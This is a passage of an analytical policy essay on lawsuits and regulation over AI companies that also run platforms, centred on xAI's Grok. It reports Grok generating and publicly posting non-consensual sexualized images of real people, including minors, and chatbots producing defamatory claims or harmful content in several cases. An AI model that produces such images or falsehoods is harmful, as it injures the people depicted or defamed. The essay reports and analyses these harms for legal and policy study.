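Courts disagree about whether a platform can be sued for recommending harmful content that someone else made. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that TikTok's recommendations were TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect it from a suit over a video of a choking challenge. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has been more favorable to platforms. *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* (Curley, 2026) describes two Rohingya women who asked the full court to reconsider their suit over Facebook's algorithms, while Meta defended the court's reading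 of Section 230. In a New York case over a teenager's death, a judge found it plausible that Meta and TikTok had gone beyond "neutral assistance" in promoting content, according to the magazine Reason. The judge had to assume at that stage that the complaint was true.

Plaintiffs have also sued over the design of feeds rather than any particular post. MLex's *Social media companies fail to get judgment against school district* (2026) reports that Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok's owner must face a Kentucky school system's claims. The judge found evidence of defects that encourage compulsive use and are separate enough from content to fall outside Section 230.

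This disagreement matters less for a feed of the company's own AI videos. If OpenAI counts as a creator of a Sora video, Section 230 doesn't protect OpenAI from liability for that video, whether or not the feed recommended it. The recommendation would still affect how many people saw the video and how much harm it did.

However, common ownership may not settle whether an affiliated company counts as "another" provider. Canada's privacy commissioner addressed X Corp. and X.AI LLC as separate companies in 2026, well after they came under one owner. X Corp. could argue that it only hosts what a different legal entity generates. A plaintiff can avoid that argument by suing the entity that runs the model, as the women in a California class action did.

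### Suits over what chatbots write

The best-known American ruling on harm from a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company, whose app lets people talk with fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about design defects, such as failing to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

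Character Technologies argued that its users have a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway let the company assert its users' rights but was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. The company did not raise Section 230 in its motion to dismiss, so she never ruled on it. In January 2026 the two sides told the court they had agreed to settle, and no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

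Product liability claims fit a merged AI company better than they fit a host. A plaintiff can sue over a missing age check or a weak filter without asking a court to treat the company as the publisher of someone else's words. However, an image generator's design is hard to separate from the content it produces. A filter that allows nude pictures of real people is a design choice, but the harm comes from the pictures.

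Defamation cases raise the question of authorship more directly. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT generated a claim in reply to a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. She found that the journalist, who had seen warnings about errors and soon discovered the claim was false, could not reasonably have taken it as fact. She also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any damage.

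OpenAI won under ordinary defamation law, without relying on Section 230. So losing that immunity doesn't make a company liable for every false sentence its model writes. A plaintiff still has to prove fault, which is difficult when no employee knew about the sentence beforehand.

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in 2025, alleging that an AI Overview falsely said the state's attorney general was suing it and that customers canceled contracts as a result. Google may find it harder to rely on the Walters ruling, because a customer looking up a company has less reason to be suspicious than a journalist testing a chatbot's summary against a document. If Wolf River told Google about the error and the error kept appearing, Wolf River could also argue that Google was at fault from then on.

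### The suits over Grok's pictures

Not all the lawsuits against xAI concern the merged product. They follow different pictures along different paths.

| Plaintiffs | Path of the pictures, as alleged | Main court steps in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children | Users had Grok alter her photographs on X | Sued in New York in January; a judge ordered the case moved to Texas |
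| Four people in a proposed class action in San José | Grok posted altered photographs of three of them on X; the fourth's pictures did not appear there | Sued in January; the judge refused to move or pause the case in September |
| Three Tennessee teenagers, later joined by two other women | An outside app running on xAI's model, and for the two others Grok itself | Sued in California in March; amended the complaint in July |
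| Baltimore | Grok's images in general, under consumer protection law | Sued in March |

The San José case is the clearest test of a product that both generates and publishes content. According to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*, a woman from Ohio posted a photograph on 1 January and says Grok publicly posted at least six altered versions over the next two days. A man from New Jersey found two altered versions of a shirtless photograph the day after he posted it. They reported the pictures to X.

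In the Tennessee case, the plaintiffs have to connect xAI to pictures produced by someone else's app. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, expected the case to test the boundaries of Section 230. The plaintiffs also face an older difficulty, because several companies can blame one another. The expanded suit includes Stability AI, whose downloadable models allegedly became the basis for nudify apps. The plaintiffs' law firm, Lieff Cabraser, says Stability AI released the models without adequate safeguards.

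NPR's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* lists claims including negligence, defective design, public nuisance and profiting from sex trafficking. If a court accepts the trafficking claim, Section 230's exception for such claims might let it continue even if the law's immunity covered AI output. The other claims have no such exception, so the plaintiffs need to show that xAI was a creator of the material or that they are suing over xAI's own design.

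One new plaintiff alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abusive images from a photograph taken when she was 11. She says xAI sent only the original photograph to the national tip center and did not respond when the police asked for the generated images. If so, the company's better records were of little use to investigators until somebody could compel it to hand them over.

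Later suits focus more on how xAI built Grok. In November, two state attorneys general alleged that the companies' design choices led to the spread of abuse images, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). In a proposed class action from August, the plaintiff alleges that xAI reuses Grok's abusive output as training data, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. These are also allegations, but a court that accepted them would find it hard to see Grok as a neutral tool.

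### The user as the real author

xAI has argued that users are responsible for Grok's output, and in July 2026 it took that argument to court by suing a Grok user in Texas, whom it accused of making child sexual abuse material. It wants him to pay what his victims' lawsuits cost the company, as its terms of service require. In the filing, quoted by the technology policy blog Techdirt in *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026), xAI said that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the tip center, leading to at least 244 arrests.

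Some of this is persuasive. Users who make such images commit a serious crime and break the company's rules. The arrests also show that a company that records every prompt can help catch people an outside host might never identify, although the tip center has called most of xAI's reports useless.

xAI's terms of service only divide the cost of liability between xAI and its user. They don't bind a victim who never agreed to them, so she can still collect from xAI if a court finds it liable. xAI would then have to recover the money from a user who may be unable to pay. Section 230 protects xAI only for content created by others, and content can have more than one creator. To use that protection, xAI would need to show that the user was the sole creator, or that Grok added nothing that made the picture unlawful.

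### Free speech

A merged company that defends its output as its own protected speech can undermine its defense under Section 230, which covers content supplied by another provider. If Grok's pictures are xAI's own expression, xAI loses its best argument under that law. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia used this reasoning against TikTok. In *Garcia*, Character Technologies avoided the problem by relying on its users' right to receive speech.

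The argument is strong for much of what image generators make. Satire of a politician is lawful, and a company that had to pay every offended subject would probably block it. The First Amendment gives much less protection to child abuse images or proven defamation. Non-consensual nude images of adults are more contested, because a law against them has to leave room for news, art and criticism.

xAI tested this in Minnesota, where it sued to block a state ban on nudification technology. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) argued that the law was not narrowly tailored, and reported that a judge had asked why the company waited three months to sue if the matter was urgent. In September, U.S. District Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law, even though the Justice Department had supported the company, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). He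 found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favored the state, as quoted in Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. That decision lets the state enforce the ban while the case continues, but it is not a final judgment on whether the ban is constitutional.

### Terms of service that bind the victim

The woman in the altered photograph has a contract with X because she posted the photograph there. Since November 2024, X's terms have directed users to bring lawsuits in northern Texas. This gives a merged company a defense against its victims that a separate generator, such as an outside nudify app, would lack because she has no contract with it.

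St. Clair's case shows how much a company can do with such terms. After she sued in New York, xAI sued her in Texas for breaking them, which her lawyers called "jurisdictional bullying" (Law360's case page for *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp*). A New York judge then ordered her suit moved to Texas. In July he declined to delay the move while she asked an appeals court to intervene (Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images*, 2026). In August xAI was still asking the Texas court to let its suit against her continue (Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*).

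The judge in San José kept the case in California, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. xAI had argued that the three X users twice clicked "Got it" on a notice about new terms and kept using their accounts. Their lawyers answered that the company had produced no screenshot of the sign-up screens. The New Jersey man opened his account in 2009, when X's terms had no clause binding users to later versions. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told KQED that X's choice of Texas courts was "a form of judge shopping" and that courts are inconsistent about updated terms.

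Other rulings are just as mixed. In October 2025, a California judge sent an antitrust suit against X to Texas because the software company that brought it hadn't shown enough hardship to override a valid forum-selection clause (MLex's *X wins transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* (2025)). In August 2026, another California judge refused to move a Grok user's privacy suit to Texas. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports that the user's side won by arguing that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not make the terms conspicuous enough. A company can fix that with a clearer screen, so the defense may get stronger.

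Companies have fair reasons for clauses that fix where users can sue, since one with hundreds of millions of users would otherwise face similar suits in every state, with conflicting orders. Arbitration clauses are harder to justify from the public's standpoint because they take disputes out of court altogether. In 2024 a federal judge in Maryland sent a man's defamation claim over Microsoft's AI search answers to arbitration, where a decision would set no precedent.

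### Early appeals and ordinary hosts

Defendants in American federal courts usually have to wait for a final judgment before they appeal, but Meta wanted an exception. Thousands of plaintiffs, including many states, accuse it of designing Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by children. The trial judge had ruled that Section 230 barred some of their claims but not others. Meta argued that Section 230 gives it immunity from being sued at all, and that an appeal after trial can't restore that immunity.

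On 10 August 2026 a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel unanimously disagreed and dismissed the appeal. It held that Section 230 is a defense to liability, which a court can still apply after a trial. The panel did not decide which claims against Meta Section 230 blocks. Ars Technica's *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial* (2026) gives a trial date of 19 August and Meta's estimate of the damages the states wanted.

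Under the ruling, xAI could not automatically appeal before trial if it lost on Section 230 in San José. The plaintiffs could then start collecting internal documents, which may matter as much as any damages when the company holds the only full record of what its model made. Texas is in a different appeals circuit, which doesn't have to follow the ruling, so where the case is heard could also affect how soon xAI can appeal.

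The Ninth Circuit's ruling applies equally to companies that only host what others write. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope (2026) argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that small services will have to pay to fight long lawsuits they would eventually win under Section 230, and may delete lawful posts to avoid that expense. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) makes the same argument, quoting the Roommates.com ruling, whose author feared that websites would suffer "death by ten thousand duck-bites".

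The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had supported the plaintiffs, welcomes the ruling as a blow to large technology companies in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026), but notes that it leaves the main Section 230 arguments undecided.

Trial judges can still dismiss weak cases early, as one did for TikTok and Google in December 2025. But those companies had to win dismissal twice, because the judge let the plaintiffs amend their complaint after the first ruling. A small forum might not be able to afford the legal fees for a second motion to dismiss.

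People who want AI companies to lose Section 230 protection and people who want to protect hosts can mostly both get what they want. Techdirt describes the law's purpose as putting liability on whoever created the unlawful content, a principle that gives little protection to a company whose model created it. A court could hold that a company is a creator of its own model's pictures and leave the protection for uploaded ones intact. Weakening Section 230 for everyone, by delaying appeals or repealing the law, would also affect merged companies, but it would reduce protection for independent hosts such as Reddit that can still refuse Grok's pictures.

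### How much easier a merger makes it to sue

The Grok cases support part of the earlier argument for direct enforcement, that a merger leaves the victim with one rich defendant that both made the picture and published it. St. Clair sued about two weeks after the surge began, and the San José class action followed eight days later. These plaintiffs did not have to trace an anonymous app maker or work out which company hosted what. The Tennessee plaintiffs, whose pictures came through an outside app, have a more complicated case.

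The reported rulings in these suits concern where the plaintiffs may sue, when a case may proceed and whether the plaintiffs may stay anonymous. They don't yet show that xAI will have to pay. A merged company is easy to find, but it can afford to contest each of these matters, and it can base its arguments on a contract with many of its victims. The prediction would look much stronger if a court held that Section 230 doesn't cover Grok's pictures and an appeals court agreed.

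Lawsuits are slow. The states sued Meta in 2023 and waited almost three years for a trial date. St. Clair spent much of 2026 arguing about which court should hear her case. X, by contrast, changed the @Grok account within weeks of the surge.

Settlements limit what other people gain from a case. The Garcia settlement left other families with one trial judge's preliminary ruling, which no other judge has to follow. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in 2025 over false statements by its chatbot, and within months Meta settled and took him on as an adviser. Plaintiffs can have good reasons to accept such terms, but the next person a chatbot defames has to argue the same legal questions from the beginning.

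Most people whose photographs Grok altered will probably never sue. The St. Clair, San José and Tennessee cases have ten individual plaintiffs in total, while the Times estimated that Grok posted 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. Some victims don't know about the pictures, and others can't afford a lawyer or fear the attention. xAI asked the San José court to make the plaintiffs reveal their names. The judge refused, finding their fear of threats and retaliation reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*.

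A class action could cover some of these people without each having to sue. The merger would make them easier to identify, because @Grok posted its pictures in public replies and the company should be able to work out whose photographs it altered. But the judge would first have to certify the class, and xAI could argue that claims over a bikini picture of an adult and an abuse image of a child are too different to try together.

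## The enforcement record of regulators

A lawsuit requires a victim who is willing to sue and able to wait for a result, but regulators can demand changes to a whole product without such a victim. Authorities in Europe, Asia and North America took action over Grok in 2026. Most of the laws they enforce assign duties by role, because legislators had a chain of separate companies in mind.

| Law | Who has the duty | Main duty | Since |
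|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Hosts, and above all very large platforms | Handle reports of illegal content; very large platforms must also assess and reduce systemic risks | 2023 for the largest platforms, 2024 for other hosts |
| EU AI Act, marking | Providers, which put AI systems on the market | Mark AI output so that software can recognize it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for older systems |
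| EU AI Act, deepfake labels | Deployers, which use AI systems professionally | Tell viewers that a deepfake is artificial | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, nudification ban | Mainly providers | Keep systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material off the market | 2 December 2026 |
| UK Online Safety Act | Services where users share content, search engines and publishers of pornography | Assess the risk of illegal content and remove it | March 2025 for illegal content |
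| US Take It Down Act | Platforms that mainly carry users' content | Remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request | 19 May 2026 |

### One company in several roles

The Digital Services Act protects a host from liability for illegal material it doesn't know about, but only if a user provided that material. An image generated by Grok therefore raises the same question of who authored it under the Act as it does under Section 230.

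The AI Act's labeling duties began on 2 August (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Companies with systems already on the market had four more months to add machine-readable marks. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says this delay did not apply to the other duties, such as labeling deepfakes.

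These duties may work better after a merger. Someone who alters a photograph for his own amusement isn't a deployer under the AI Act, because the definition excludes personal use. A company that only hosts the picture isn't one either, so when separate companies handle generation and hosting, perhaps nobody has to label the picture visibly. When @Grok posts the picture, the company that runs the account is arguably the deployer and has to label it. That company also controls whether the machine-readable mark survives on its network. In the 2025 test with a Sora video, all eight platforms removed the mark.

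The nudification ban comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) gives 2 December as its first day. A provider can break the ban in two ways:

- It offers a system whose intended purpose is to make such material.
- Its system makes such material foreseeably and repeatably, without significant technical changes by the user, and lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse that people report.

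A nudify app falls under the first. Grok would have to fall under the second, and the January evidence is directly relevant because AI Forensics found that simple, direct prompts worked. The company would answer that it has since added several layers of safeguards. But safeguards count as adequate only if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the material, and Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that X and xAI had not shown that theirs worked. The duty to correct reported misuse also continues after release, which partly answers the earlier complaint that the AI Act barely covers what a system produces in use.

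A large company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The maximum for unmarked output is €15 million or 3%.

The ban prompted by the scandal covers realistic images of intimate parts or sexual acts, but not partly nude pictures that show neither. Most of the images in the January counts showed people in underwear, bikinis or other minimal clothing, so the ban would probably not have covered many of those pictures of adults. X's own January rule, which covered bikinis, goes further. In April 2026, Canadian legislators amended a criminal bill to include "nearly nude" AI images, but voted down a proposal to cover images of people in transparent bathing suits or with added blood or bruises.

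Britain's Online Safety Act imposes duties where users can come across one another's content, so it covers pictures that @Grok posts on X but may not cover a chatbot that talks to one person at a time. In February 2026, Ofcom said that because of the way the Act treats chatbots, it couldn't investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. Researchers found that service's output more graphic than @Grok's on X. The government promised the same month to bring all chatbots under the Act's rules on illegal content.

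The Take It Down Act deals only with pictures that are already online. Once the woman in the altered photograph sends a valid request, X has 48 hours to remove the picture and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. But Grok can make a slightly different picture from the same photograph the next day, and she would have to send another request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty, and she can't sue X herself for missing the deadline. Like the EU ban, the Act covers intimate images but not ordinary bikini pictures.

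Data protection law depends much less on which company hosts the content. A company that feeds a woman's photograph into a model has to justify that use of her personal data, whether it calls itself a developer, a host or both. That may be why privacy authorities could act against the standalone app when Ofcom couldn't.

### Which regulator is in charge

Merging a model with a platform also changes which regulator supervises the AI system. The amended AI Act makes the AI Office, part of the European Commission, solely responsible for most AI systems that a company builds on its own group's general-purpose model, and for those built into a very large platform. Grok on X meets both conditions. A national authority still supervises a nudify app that runs on another company's model.

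In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework for enforcing the EU's ban on AI nudification tools, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still reachable in the EU when NewsIreland.EU published *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) on 3 December. The ban was then only a day old, which is too soon to judge it. Still, gatekeeper theory predicts this early difficulty for small, scattered wrongdoers, whereas Grok's owner is large and easy to find.

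The drawback of this arrangement is that it relies heavily on one body, the AI Office. If a national regulator asks the Office to act against a system like Grok, the Office has up to four months just to say whether it will.

Officials may also have trouble using information they already have. They can use information obtained under the Digital Services Act to enforce the AI Act, or vice versa, "only provided the undertaking agrees". If the Commission learns from X's internal records, while investigating the platform, that Grok's filters fail, it may have to request the same records again under the AI Act before using them to enforce the nudification ban. The restriction protects companies from having documents they handed over under one law used against them under another. It is a bigger obstacle when one company is the subject of both cases and holds nearly all the evidence.

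A company that is both a platform and a provider doesn't automatically face the maximum fines under both laws, 6% of turnover under one plus 7% under the other, because authorities have to take into account any final penalty for the same conduct.

The AI Office has opened a confidential channel where people who work with AI providers can report violations. These reports matter more after a merger, when employees are the most likely whistleblowers.

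### X's risk reports

The amended AI Act makes a very large platform's yearly risk assessment and audit the "first point of entry" for an AI system built into that platform. The AI Office can still investigate on its own, but it is supposed to begin with what the company has written about itself.

X has published three of these reports. None mentioned Grok or assessed it as a risk, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), which summarizes Vergnolle's forthcoming study. In one report, X called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item". X treated the protection of minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and controlling minors' access to the platform, which does nothing for a child whose photograph an adult uploads.

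X has a partial excuse because @Grok could not edit photographs until about April 2025, so the earliest report could not have described that feature. But a platform must also send the Commission a separate report before it introduces a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on its risks. On 26 January, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X did so for Grok, among other questions, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

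The dispute is over what X had to include in its risk assessment. The Digital Services Act requires a very large platform to assess risks from its service, from "related systems", and from the ways people use the service. Vergnolle examined the corporate and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's service or a related system. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) also describes Grok as a tool "developed by the provider of X". But X Corp. and X.AI LLC are separate legal entities, and xAI has compared @Grok to an ordinary user account.

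Treating @Grok as only a user wouldn't help X much, because its thousands of sexualized pictures an hour would still be a use of X's service, and X would have to assess the risk. The argument for leaving out the standalone app is stronger, because pictures made there reach X only if somebody posts them. But the "Edit Image" button on X sent people straight to Grok's website.

According to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*, the Commission is also examining X's switch to a recommendation system based on Grok. This fourth use of Grok is even harder to separate from X, because if the same technology helps decide which posts people see, X can hardly treat all of it as an outside product.

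Whether Grok counts as part of X's platform matters because other checks under the Digital Services Act rely on the company's risk assessment. X must pay an independent auditor every year to examine its compliance, including that assessment, but an auditor who accepts the company's description of its service may never look at Grok. The Act also gives researchers rights to data about the platform's risks. If Grok is outside the platform, those rights don't cover its records of prompts and refusals, which only the company has. A proper assessment might also have had to explain why Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents that Vergnolle cites.

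Leaving a product out of a report may be easier to punish than describing it badly, though. On 3 December the European Commission reached a preliminary finding against Meta over fraudulent advertising on Facebook and Instagram. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) argues that Meta identified the risk but analyzed it inadequately, with little change over four yearly reports. To win that case, the Commission has to show that Meta's analysis was not good enough. In X's case, it may only need to show that Grok belonged in the report, since there is no analysis to dispute.

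### The fine of December 2025 and researchers' access to data

The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, about three weeks before the surge in altered pictures, for breaches unrelated to Grok's output. eucrim's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* lists three: X's blue checkmarks deceived users, its public archive of advertisements fell short of the rules, and it obstructed researchers' access to data. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* adds that this obstruction undermined research into several systemic risks.

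The third breach was still relevant to Grok because X was failing to give researchers access when they most needed it to count the altered pictures.

The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) describes the remedy X eventually proposed. X promised to process researchers' applications faster, give them public data for free, and stop using its terms of service to forbid eligible researchers from collecting that data automatically. An outside auditor will check the changes, and X must carry out any recommendations.

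The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, thought the plan was insufficient overall, mainly because of its auditing provisions. The Commission accepted it on 16 July after clarifying several points, and gave X six months to make the changes. They are due in mid-January 2027, more than three years after the Commission opened the case, and the audit will follow.

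Even with full compliance, free public data would let researchers repeat the January counts of @Grok's posts but wouldn't show them private chats or pictures on the standalone app. The Act separately lets approved researchers ask a very large platform for data that isn't public, but whether they could get Grok's records that way depends on the same dispute about what belongs to X.

A fine of €120 million is modest. It came to $137 million at the September 2026 exchange rate, about 0.4% of the $33 billion at which Musk valued X in 2025.

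### What authorities did about Grok

| Date in 2026 | Authorities | X and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | French ministers report Grok's output to prosecutors | |
| 5 January | Ofcom contacts X | |
| 9 January | Britain's prime minister puts a ban on X among the options; Japan's Cabinet Office asks X for improvements | X limits @Grok's pictures to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia, blocks Grok | |
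| 12 January | Ofcom opens an investigation | |
| 14 January | California's attorney general announces an investigation | X announces its rule against revealing pictures of real people |
| 16 January | The Philippines blocks Grok | |
| 21 January to 1 February | All three countries lift their blocks | The company promises safety measures |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens its investigation | |
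| 3 February | French police search X's Paris offices; Britain's data protection authority opens investigations of X and xAI | |
| Later in February | Ireland's data protection authority opens an inquiry | |
| 19 March | | By this date xAI has limited Grok Imagine on its website and app to subscribers |
| June | Canada's privacy commissioner publishes his findings | xAI agrees to audits but refuses to suspend Grok Imagine |
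| November | Oregon and Virginia sue | X says it acted promptly to tighten protections |

The blocks on Grok were the fastest measures. Indonesia acted ten days after the surge began and kept Grok offline for about three weeks. Malaysia's block lasted 12 days, and the Philippine block lasted only five. The Philippine government restored access after xAI committed to removing specific tools over child safety concerns. Malaysia restored it after X said it had added safeguards, which may have been little more than the restrictions it had already announced for everyone.

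Blocking a chatbot cuts off people who use it for homework along with those who use it to make fake nude images of classmates. It also gives a government a way to silence a service for other reasons, and a court may not review the decision until later. But it allowed these governments to offer to restore access in return for changes, without first having to calculate a fine or prove a breach in a long procedure.

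Japan's government gave X's local subsidiary a written inquiry on 9 January and had received no reply more than a week later. The government could threaten only non-binding guidance, because Japan's AI law has no penalties for misuse. The company may have been busy responding to governments with stronger powers.

Canada's privacy commissioner investigated in more depth than anyone else and reached clear findings, but Canadian privacy law lets him only recommend changes, not order them, so xAI could refuse to suspend Grok Imagine. The British and Irish data protection authorities can impose large fines. The Irish inquiry covers the lawful use of personal data, privacy by design, and whether the company assessed the risks to people's data as the law requires. The last point may be a problem for xAI, which finished its privacy impact assessment about eight months after it launched Grok Imagine.

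French prosecutors have pursued individuals as well as X. Their investigation began with alleged manipulation of algorithms and data extraction, and they widened it to include Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes. They summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to a hearing on 20 April. Musk didn't attend, and the prosecutors said they could continue without him. Le Monde reported that they suspected him of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value, a suspicion no court has tested.

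Police also pursued users. By 3 March, Ireland's police had 244 investigations linked to Grok, about half of them concerning child abuse material. That is a heavy load for a small country, and it comes from trying to deal with one product's output user by user.

The European case was still open on 3 December, more than ten months after it began. That is not unusual for the Commission, which took about two years to fine X over the checkmarks and data access, and over two and a half years to reach even a preliminary finding against Meta on fraudulent advertising. An image generator can change several times in that time, so the eventual decision may be about a version of Grok that no longer exists.

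### Why the dates don't settle the cause

The share of @Grok's pictures that showed people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January. The European, Irish and British data protection investigations and the search in Paris all came later, so they cannot have caused that fall, although the company may have expected something of the kind.

It is much harder to tell which of the earlier pressures led X to act. In about ten days, journalists published counts of the pictures, Ofcom demanded an explanation, the British prime minister talked of a ban, and two countries blocked Grok, while victims complained in public throughout. X restricted @Grok to subscribers before any country had blocked it, so the blocks didn't cause that step. They might have caused X's next step, but so might any of the other pressures.

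The content of the company's changes is better evidence of regulators' influence than their timing. In January, X blocked newly generated pictures of real people in revealing clothing only in places where such pictures are illegal. A restriction that follows legal borders is hard to explain except by the law. The Philippine commitments are also fairly persuasive evidence, because the government publicly gave them as its reason for restoring access.

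Other details weigh against the law as the explanation. X applied its rule on altered photographs worldwide, including in countries with no relevant ban, and the rule covered altered images of people in bikinis, which the EU has since chosen not to prohibit. Bad publicity or nervous business partners would better explain these choices. A single worldwide rule may also be easier to run.

Regulators' record looks weaker on the standalone app. By the end of February, five major investigations were under way in Europe, along with Canada's, but sexual images of real women were still appearing on Grok's website in June. Regulators may have pushed xAI to limit image generation there to subscribers, but xAI could also have done so to make money from a popular feature.

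Researchers could learn more by sending Grok the same lawful test requests from several countries, some with strict laws on such images and some without. They could repeat the test each time a new law took effect, starting with the EU ban. If Grok became stricter only where the law changed, legal pressure would be the most likely reason. If it changed everywhere at once, the law would be only one of many possible causes.

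### Political pressure on the regulators

On 10 January, Anna Paulina Luna, a member of the US Congress, called for sanctions against Britain if it banned X. On 24 September, the US Justice Department said it had applied to support X's challenge in the EU's General Court to the €120 million fine (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The department had already sided with Musk's companies in a lawsuit over gas turbines at a data center in Mississippi.

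A senior Justice Department official accused the Commission of trying to extend its authority to American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". A Commission spokesman replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to write laws protecting its citizens. The jurisdictional complaint seems weak when a service has millions of European users. American officials also object more broadly that the Digital Services Act amounts to censorship. That objection generally deserves more attention, because "systemic risk" is a loose term that regulators could stretch to cover lawful speech. But it has little force against a rule letting researchers see public data, and even less against a rule on sexual images of children.

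Vergnolle regards the Grok case as a test. If the Commission can't get results where the illegality is least in doubt, she expects it to do worse on disinformation or addictive design. She also describes intense American pressure to scale back enforcement, and wonders whether Europe needed a new ban when it had not enforced the law it already had. The ban's supporters can reasonably answer that the Digital Services Act deals with risks on X but may not apply to pictures that people make and keep on Grok's own app, while a duty on the provider applies to both.

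There is no clear sign so far that the pressure has stopped the Commission from acting against large platforms. Besides the finding against Meta, it issued a preliminary finding against TikTok in November for leading people into harmful "rabbit holes" through its feed (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). But both findings are preliminary, and outsiders can't tell whether the Commission would have decided the Grok case sooner without the dispute with Washington.

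The merger makes this kind of pressure more effective in one respect. A government that wants to shield Grok has to persuade only the Commission, which supervises both the model and the platform, whereas 27 national authorities would be harder to pressure at the same time. If the General Court annuls the fine and the decision behind it, X may no longer have to carry out its promises on data access, and researchers would again have to collect Grok's pictures on X's terms.

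## Pressure through app stores and other outside suppliers

A supplier can threaten to stop doing business with a merged company without having to prove that the company broke the law. The company then has to change or find another supplier. The strength of this threat depends on what the company still needs from others.

| Layer | SpaceX (Grok and X) | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
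| Chips | Buys mainly from Nvidia | Designs its own, which other firms manufacture, and buys more | Buys most, designs some | Buys most, is developing its own |
| Data centers | Owns them and rents some capacity to others | Owns most | Owns most, rents some | Rents most |
| AI model | Own | Own | Own | Own |
| Hosting | Mostly its own | Own | Own | Mostly rented |
| Feed | X | Search and YouTube | Facebook, Instagram and Vibes | None since Sora closed |
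| App store | Needs Apple and Google | Owns Google Play, needs Apple for iPhones | Needs Apple and Google | Needs Apple and Google |
| Payments | Needs card networks and the stores' billing | Runs its own store billing, needs card networks | Needs card networks and the stores' billing | Needs card networks and the stores' billing |
| Internet access | Owns Starlink, but most users connect through others | Mostly other companies' networks | Mostly other companies' networks | Other companies' networks |

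OpenAI depends most on other companies and Google least. If Google's own image generator broke the rules of Google Play, Google would have to discipline itself, and Apple would be the only outside app store owner that could take action. A company can therefore take over the suppliers that could put pressure on it, as well as the platforms that would check its content.

SpaceX has done this with internet access. When Brazil's Supreme Court ordered internet providers to block X in August 2024, SpaceX's Starlink at first refused, objecting that the court had frozen its bank accounts to cover X's fines, but it gave in within days. Elon Musk controlled both SpaceX and X, although they had not yet merged. Starlink serves few of X's users, so its refusal had little effect on the block, but a refusal would matter more in a country where many people had no other connection.

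### The demand to remove X and Grok

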